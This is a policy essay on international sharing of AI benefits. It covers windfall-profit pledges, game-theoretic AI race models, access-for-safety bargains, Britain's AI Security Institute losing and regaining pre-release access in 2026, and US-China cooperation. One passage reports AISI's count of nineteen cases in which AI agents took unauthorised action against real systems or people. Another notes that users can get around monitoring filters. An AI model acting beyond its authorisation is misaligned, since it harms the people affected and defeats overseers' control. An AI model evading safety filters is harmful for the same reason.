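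Access is simpler to provide. A standard ChatGPT subscription costs $20 a month, which over a year is at least 20 percent of the average income in a low-income country. Governments could subsidise it, as donors do with vaccines, or developers could charge less in poor countries. In early 2025 Dennis and colleagues found that no leading developer did so, partly because customers elsewhere could pretend to be in the country with lower prices. OpenAI released a low-priced plan in India that August, which suggests the problem is manageable, at least for a more limited product.

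Money could come from higher foreign aid, from a global fund that owns shares in AI companies, or from the companies themselves. The best-known proposal for companies to contribute is the Windfall Clause, which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues put forward in 2019. Under it, a company would promise to give away part of its profits if they ever exceeded a very high threshold, such as a noticeable fraction of world output.

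Suppose a company promises to give away 20 percent of any annual profit above 1 percent of world output (about $1.1 trillion). Nvidia, with a profit of $120 billion, would owe nothing. A company that made $1.6 trillion would owe $100 billion, or about $143 a year for each of the nearly 700 million people in extreme poverty. Companies might agree to such a promise early because it costs them nothing unless their profits pass the threshold, and it improves their reputation in the meantime.

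Companies that promised to share windfall profits would have a strong reason to break the promise once it became expensive, so it would have to be legally binding. Shareholders might object that it conflicts with the company's duty to them. OpenAI had a similar arrangement, under which profits above a limit would go to its non-profit parent. It removed the limit in 2025 to attract investors, well before there was any windfall to share.

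Rich governments have selfish reasons to pay for other countries' access to AI. Subsidised access wins customers for their companies and may win votes for their positions at the United Nations. It can also keep a country from relying on a rival superpower. Some sharing protects the giver directly. The United States gives other governments, including China's, data on the positions of satellites, because a collision would endanger everyone's satellites. *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025) proposes combining money and technology transfer with measures to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading, which might make sharing more acceptable to governments that fear misuse.

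Gabriel and Kasirzadeh also make a moral case that everyone is entitled to benefit materially from advanced technology, partly because inventions build on knowledge that people all over the world have accumulated. They give the example of Volvo, where an engineer invented the three-point seat belt in 1959. The company let other carmakers use the design without paying royalties, which meant giving up some income but not its business. It is less clear who would have to pay in the case of AI, or how much, and Gabriel and Kasirzadeh leave the practical arrangements to others.

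Rich countries' record on sharing gives little reason for optimism. In 2023 only five of 31 OECD countries exceeded the United Nations' target of giving 0.7 percent of national income in aid. Wiaterek and Snoeij add that poorer countries that shared genetic samples for medical research usually failed to get a fair share of the resulting products. They expect AI benefit sharing to strengthen the United States and China, since each can choose whom to help and what to ask for in return. Recipients would therefore be wise to prefer skills and equipment they can keep.

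Governments and companies have announced much more support than they have shown to work. In 2024 the United States promised $100 million for AI skills and access in developing countries. Britain, Canada and other donors had announced a similar sum the year before, mostly for Africa. Where figures exist, actual financing has been much smaller. Between January 2020 and September 2023, the US Export-Import Bank approved nearly $8 million to help foreign buyers pay for American AI technology, which supported American exporters as much as the buyers.

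A few small projects have measured what people gained from using AI. In a 2024 World Bank trial in Nigeria, secondary-school students used a chatbot after school for six weeks with a teacher's guidance. They scored about 0.3 standard deviations higher on a final test than students who had not been offered a place, a large effect for such a short program. In Nairobi, the clinic chain Penda Health worked with OpenAI on a tool that warns clinicians about possible mistakes. Over nearly 40,000 patient visits, clinicians with the tool made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors than those without it, though their patients did not clearly recover better. Both projects used an existing American model and put much of their effort into training local staff to use it.

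## What sharing or withholding does to cooperation on AI safety

Sharing AI's benefits might also make AI safer. If a country expects to gain even when a rival builds the most powerful AI first, it has less reason to neglect safety to win. Game theorists have worked out how this could happen, but the country has to believe its rival's promise to share. Most of the evidence from 2026 concerns Britain. In the autumn the US government interrupted Britain's safety testing of American models for a few weeks, and by December it had briefed Britain on newly found weaknesses in cryptography. The theorists worry most about a race with China, but there is no similar exchange with China to learn from.

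### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

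| Outcome | Value to a team |
|---|---|
| It wins and its AI is safe | 1 |
| Another team wins and that team's AI is safe | 1 − e |
| Disaster | 0 |

The letter e stands for enmity, which measures how much a team minds a rival's safe victory. At 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. If there are two teams and neither knows how capable anyone is, both choose the same safety level in equilibrium (or full safety, if the formula gives more than 1):

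s = μ / (2e)

Suppose two countries are racing, with μ at 0.64 and e at 0.8. Each chooses a safety level of 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60 percent. Neither can do better by changing its choice alone. Cutting safety by 0.01 would raise one country's chance of winning by about 1.6 percentage points. Winning instead of losing is worth 0.32 to it (the 0.4 chance that the AI is safe, times 0.8), so the higher chance of winning would add 0.005 to its expected payoff. But it would have won half the time anyway, and the cut would add a percentage point of risk to those wins, which reduces its expected payoff by the same 0.005.

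Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, added a promise by the winner to give away a fraction τ of its gains. They wrote about companies, but the arithmetic is the same for countries. The promise changes enmity from e to:

e × (1 − τ) / (1 − τd)

Here d measures how little the racers care for whatever the shared gains pay for. At 0 they value it as much as a victory of their own, and at 1 they consider it worthless. In the example, the promise has these effects:

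| What the winner promises | Enmity | Safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.8 | 0.40 | 60% |
| Half its gains, for uses both countries value fully (d = 0) | 0.4 | 0.80 | 20% |
| Half its gains, for uses they value less (d = 0.4) | 0.5 | 0.64 | 36% |
| As in the second row, but both see only an even chance that the winner will pay | 0.6 | 0.53 | 47% |

The inputs are invented, so only the direction of the changes matters. Both countries would want the promise in the second row because it raises each country's expected value from 0.24 to 0.64. Bova and colleagues found that companies also have the most to gain from such a promise when the race is most dangerous.

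The danger also grows with the number of teams in the race. With n teams, the safety level is μ/(ne), so a third country as hostile as the first two would raise the chance of disaster in the example from 60 to 73 percent. Withholding AI could therefore backfire if it led an excluded country to build its own frontier model, as Britain built its own atomic bomb. This is a minor worry for now, because an ally would be less hostile than the formula assumes and the laboratory that European governments launched in December is far too small to join the race.

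### How luck and knowledge change the result

Armstrong and colleagues also found that knowing a rival's capabilities can make disaster more likely. If the two countries in the example knew each other's capabilities, the chance of disaster would again be 73 percent instead of 60, because a leader with a rival close behind cuts its precautions to stay ahead. This result weighs against proposals for governments to tell each other what their models can do.

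The result depends on the assumption that the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, allowed for luck:

chance of winning = 1 / (1 + exp(−m × lead))

The lead is the difference between the two countries' scores, and m, or "decisiveness", is how strongly that lead affects who wins. A country with a lead of 0.2 wins 60 percent of the time if m is 2 and 98 percent of the time if m is 20. When small leads are decisive and enmity is high, two evenly matched countries that can see each other's progress will take great risks. When luck matters more, openness is safer than secrecy on the whole, because countries that discover they are far apart compete less hard. In one case that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, openness stops being safer when m rises above about 6, where a country with a lead of 0.2 wins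 77 percent of the time.

Whether governments should be open about AI capabilities therefore depends partly on how much a small lead is worth, which Davidson and Kokotajlo also disagree about. Secrecy can also do harm, because a country may race to catch up with a rival that is actually behind. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were turning out missiles like sausages. The US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States hurried to build long-range missiles. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that by the time the United States learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 of them and the Soviet Union had 4.

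*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models countries that learn as they go and can either use a new technology at once or wait until they understand it better. A country that is hopelessly behind gives up. A capable country that is somewhat behind and very hostile is the most dangerous, because it can win only by cutting corners. If it catches up, the shared risk falls. But if the two countries are only moderately hostile, a close race is riskier than an uneven one. Helping a follower catch up could therefore make the world safer or more dangerous, depending on how hostile it is.

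Sharing safety research isn't certain to help either. A country that learns how to make a risky system somewhat safer may use it when it would otherwise have waited. Stafford and colleagues find that this is less of a problem when countries are very hostile to each other, because they are already willing to take the risk.

Their examples also suggest that the theory applies less to allies than it first seems. They think Britain would be unlikely to sacrifice safety to catch up with an American weapon. If allies aren't racing the leader, sharing with them can't do much to slow the race directly. It could still help by giving them a reason to enforce export controls, test models or avoid aligning with a rival.

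### Which promises a rival would believe

In the example, doubt about payment removed about two-thirds of the promise's benefit. Some doubt is reasonable, because the payment is due only once the winner has very powerful AI and may no longer fear anyone's courts or sanctions. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a winner might be able to disrupt legal proceedings. They find that companies would rarely want to withdraw from the agreement after learning who was ahead. This is somewhat reassuring about the period before anyone wins, but less so about the period after.

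*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) explains why technology may be a better payment than money. If the leader pays the follower every year to stay out of the race, the follower drops further behind until it can no longer compete, and the leader then has no reason to keep paying. The follower can foresee this, so it refuses the deal at the start. A single large payment also fails, because the follower can take the money and keep racing.

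If the leader instead shares some of its discoveries, the follower stays close enough to start racing again, and that threat gives the leader a reason to keep its side of the deal. Stafford and Trager compare this with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries gave up nuclear weapons in return for civilian nuclear technology. They find that such a deal can hold even if neither side can check the other perfectly. But when being first is very valuable, the deal works only if the gap between the two is neither too small nor too large. A follower that is far behind can't credibly threaten to race, and one that is nearly level may prefer to try to win.

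The most complete form of sharing would be for every developer to immediately publish what it learns about improving AI. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies moving from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, this takes 18 months if the companies race. It takes 69 months if they publish everything immediately, the same as under a common rule, because no company can get ahead and each company's research adds to the danger of its own systems.

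In Gan's main case, slowing down cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 percent to about 4 percent. The 75 percent is an assumption taken from another scenario, so the size of the drop means little. Gan also points out that real companies publish late, keep some research private and can't stop foreign rivals from reading what they publish.

### Trading access for safety commitments

Several proposals would offer countries access to AI in exchange for safety commitments. For example, the United States could let an ally use models that aren't on general sale if the ally agreed to stop weaponised AI from spreading through its territory. Cullen O'Keefe has sketched a coalition called "Chips for Peace" whose members would regulate AI at home, keep dangerous capabilities from spreading and share the benefits of AI to make up for the burden of regulation.

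Cheap access to AI and medical technology might satisfy a country that has no frontier developer to give up, but probably not China. A government that stopped its own frontier development would want protection in case the leader later broke the agreement, such as a say in how the leader used its best models. The leader would then be sharing power as well as benefits, which is much harder to win domestic support for.

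*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) makes one of the most detailed proposals. Countries would require risk assessments and independent tests of frontier models. An international AI agency would check these national systems and also promote access and benefit sharing. Under a "Secure Chips Agreement", only countries that met the agency's standards could import the best AI chips. The United States and its allies would train the largest models together in a public-private partnership, and agreements with adversaries would come last.

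Chips suit this plan well because so few companies can make them. According to Belfield, each item that nuclear exporters control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the AI supply chain have between one and three. The partnership would also let allies such as Germany or South Korea help build a model, not just use it, which would make it harder to cut off their access suddenly.

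The plan depends on frontier AI continuing to need huge numbers of advanced chips. Belfield accepts that the plan would make much less sense if better algorithms reduced that need or if developers could spread training across many sites. Despite chip controls, the best Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by only about seven months on average, which suggests that controlling chips gives less control over AI than the comparison with uranium implies.

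The American chip rules of November 2026 don't depend on whether the buyer's country regulates AI. The US government is using access to chips to prevent their diversion and favour American owners, and is asking for very little on AI safety in return.

If Washington did ask, Clare and colleagues warn, a powerful country could use the same arrangement to push weaker ones into policies unrelated to safety. Kenya could hardly refuse if it would otherwise lose the chips or models it had come to rely on. An international agency that decided who had met the standards would reduce this danger, if the supplier accepted its decisions.

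### The case against wider access

The main objection to all these bargains is that sharing could make the world more dangerous. Clare and colleagues mention that it could give more people systems with dangerous capabilities and bring more competitors into the race. A government that receives computing power for medical research can also use it to train a model that finds software flaws. India used a Canadian research reactor to make a nuclear explosive, which shows that a recipient can change its mind about a promise of peaceful use.

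Monitored access would avoid part of the problem. The developer keeps the model on its own servers, records what users do and blocks dangerous requests. It can offer an older or single-purpose model and end access if something goes wrong. Anthropic's scanning service for Mythos 5 works roughly like this.

Monitoring isn't secure enough to justify giving everyone access. Users can lie about who they are, get around the filters, or train a rival model on the answers. Monitoring also doesn't prevent theft. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at AISI, told the Guardian in October that AI companies lack the security to stop an adversary country from stealing their models (Butcher, 2026, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*). If Irving is right, denying an allied hospital or ministry access to a model does little to keep China or Russia from getting it, though it may still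 stop criminals.

A developer considers monitored access safe to offer in a bargain because it can end access at any moment, but the recipient can't count on it for the same reason. A country that gave up its own AI programme in exchange could no longer threaten to compete if the service stopped. By Stafford and Trager's reasoning, a rival would trust only benefits that leave it able to compete, such as discoveries it can keep, and these are also the riskiest to share. Monitored access is therefore much better suited to allies and safety testers, who need to use a model and don't intend to build a competing one.

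### Britain's testers lose access and regain it

Sharing American models with AISI should be easy to justify, because it is a government institute in a close ally and its findings also help the developers. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) reports that in July 2026 AISI published an account of nineteen occasions, across ten test runs, when AI agents took unauthorised action against real systems or people. But AISI has no legal right to see American models before release, so it relies on companies to let it test them voluntarily.

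On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI new models until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) says that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and that a British official confirmed the report the next day. A senior American official said the aim was to secure US systems before partners received the models, and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model "because they're American companies". That is hard to reconcile with AISI's earlier pre-release tests, unless American agencies had always tested the models first.

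Politics may also have played a part. Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026) reports that President Trump had said "globalist" organisations should not interfere in the development of American models. On 29 September six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. Gan notes that the accord contains no penalties and doesn't limit how fast the companies develop AI.

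The request affected several models within days. Anthropic did not give AISI its new Mythos 5.1, which it said was available only to a set of American organisations. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that the request also covered Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the two companies had launched on 22 September. AISI could still examine a public model after its release, as any customer can, but by then attackers could already be using whatever it found.

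Testing a model in the United States first gives the US government time to warn American power companies if the model can break into their computers. British power companies are exposed to the same model but would get the warning later. The delay also means that developers don't have AISI's second opinion when they could most easily act on it. Nobody has published an example of a flaw that AISI would have caught during the delay, so the harm may have been small.

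The gap was short. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its decision and that companies could again give AISI early access. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) carried the news but had no immediate response from the companies or Trump's representatives. Butcher, summarising the Telegraph, attributes the change to behind-the-scenes lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, and says the restored access covers unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

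Lobbying was probably only part of the reason. Two days before the Telegraph's report, Trump's new AI task force had said that developers must report security incidents, so the administration may already have been taking safety more seriously. Still, Britain did better than at the G7 summit in June, when it asked the United States to exempt all British citizens and companies from the ban on Anthropic's models and got nothing. Early access for one institute is a much smaller request, and Washington gets useful test results in return.

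Britain has not adopted the American view of regulation in exchange for access. Andy Burnham, now prime minister, has promised to use Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies next year to seek common safety standards. Narayan planned to say in a speech the day after the reversal that frontier companies can't be left to regulate themselves. If Washington objects, it can again ask the companies to stop sharing, because they still give AISI access voluntarily.

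### The cryptography findings

Two months later the US government shared unusually sensitive knowledge with Britain. On 5 December 2026, *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* announced that unreleased models had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had made their discoveries separately, and both had told the US government first. They did not name the algorithms or publish their methods. They said the public faced no immediate threat and that the newer American standards, designed to resist quantum computers, were unaffected.

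*UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat...* (The Record, 2026) reports that the US government briefed Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use. Britain therefore received enough information to plan its defences, though it isn't clear whether it saw the methods or had the models that found the weaknesses.

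Knowledge of this kind is easier to share than a model. A government that knows which algorithms are weak can decide which systems to replace first. Everyone else got a vaguer warning, which still has some value because the newer standards are public. A bank in Nairobi or a hospital in Seoul can start switching to them without knowing exactly what is wrong with the old ones. A public warning also reaches rivals, so a bank in Shanghai can do the same.

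The order in which people found out still mattered. On 2 December, three days before the public announcement, the US National Security Agency urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to speed up their switch. People who know the methods might also learn to read other countries' messages, which is a reason to keep the details secret but also a temptation to keep them secret for too long. Because Britain is one of America's closest intelligence partners, the briefing it received is good evidence that Washington will warn such a partner, but only weak evidence of what it would tell Germany, let alone Kenya.

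### International bodies and national laws

Most countries can't rely on this kind of relationship and need another way to learn about risks. One is the international network of AI institutes, which began in 2024 and is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Belfield lists its founders as Britain, the United States, Singapore, South Korea, Japan, Canada, Australia, France, Germany, Italy and the EU's AI Office. Kenya joined at the network's first meeting in November 2024. China is not a member.

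The network lets members compare methods and run tests together, which is useful to a country with few specialists. But it can't make a company hand over a model, and it did not prevent the September request, although both Britain and the United States are members. A member without its own early access depends on what AISI and the American testers choose to share.

In August 2025 the United Nations General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and a regular Global Dialogue on AI Governance. All countries can take part in the dialogue, including China and the more than a hundred that have been absent from the most prominent AI governance efforts. Clare and colleagues suggested using the dialogue to negotiate benefit sharing. Neither the panel nor the dialogue covers military AI or can demand to see an unreleased model, so they are better suited to spreading published findings than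 to discovering new dangers.

National law could give a country a firmer claim. Schwab and colleagues examined the rules on general-purpose AI in twenty jurisdictions without a frontier developer, as of 30 July 2026. Sixteen of them had rules or guidance in at least three of four areas: assessing serious risks, testing models, banning dangerous uses and reporting incidents. But only 22 percent of the provisions were in binding law. Outside the European Union, no jurisdiction in the study legally required developers to have their models evaluated, and almost none of the bodies set up to evaluate models had the power to act on their findings.

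The provisions mostly deal with how people use AI. Bans on what someone does with a system were nearly four times as common as bans on what a system is able to do, so regulators often can't act until someone misuses it. This is partly because national laws apply more directly to local users than to foreign developers. Korean law, for example, covers a hospital in Seoul more directly than a laboratory in San Francisco. Schwab and colleagues note that Kenya and Nigeria are nevertheless drafting some of the most demanding duties for AI providers in the sample.

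Leicht thinks middle powers should concentrate on governing the use of AI, because the US government won't let them constrain American developers and even the EU has repeatedly delayed parts of its AI law. EU rules might still affect other countries if they require changes to the model itself, since a company may find it cheaper to sell the safer version everywhere. If the rules only require extra documents, a company can comply without changing what it offers in a country like Kenya.

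A duty to allow testing before a model goes on sale would in principle have protected AISI's access to Opus 5.5, but it would not have helped with Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic wasn't selling in Britain. Allied governments may most want to examine the models that never enter their markets, and they will still need Washington's cooperation to do so.

### How much of this applies to China

Britain was not racing the United States when it lost access to new models, and there is no sign that it became more or less careful about AI as a result. The episode is evidence about how reliably an ally can take part in safety work, but not about the prediction that sharing makes a hostile competitor more careful.

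There is little direct evidence on how sharing or withholding affects China's cooperation on AI safety. China signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks at Britain's 2023 summit, and in November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The United States was restricting China's access to chips throughout this period, so withholding did not rule out modest agreements. But neither agreement required China to give up anything it wanted or came with an offer to share AI's benefits.

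Two countries racing to build advanced AI could both gain from slowing down together. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a race would leave less time to work out how to control very capable AI and make it harder for the two to cooperate on essential safety research. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a joint pause and finds that both countries gain, but that the temptation to cheat grows. Each side's stock of chips keeps growing while its models stand still, so the longer the pause lasts, the faster a secret programme could advance. Better monitoring and quicker responses to cheating would let an agreement last longer.

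The United States and China could take some first steps without sharing their technology. *The Closing Window* (2026) suggests that the two governments tell each other where their major data centres are and give updates on what their unreleased models can do. This would build some trust and help each judge whether the other was close to something catastrophic. The United States could also hold back some of its AI development to reassure China, and *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) argues that this would be in America's interest. Washington would need AI companies to cooperate, because Chinese military researchers have treated the abilities of a private developer, Google DeepMind, as a sign of what the United States as a whole could do.

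Exchanging updates on capabilities carries the risk that Emery-Xu and colleagues identified. The best released Chinese and American models are only months apart, and if a few months' lead is decisive, proof of how close the race is could make both governments less careful. If the updates showed instead that one country was far ahead, both might feel a little less pressure to race.
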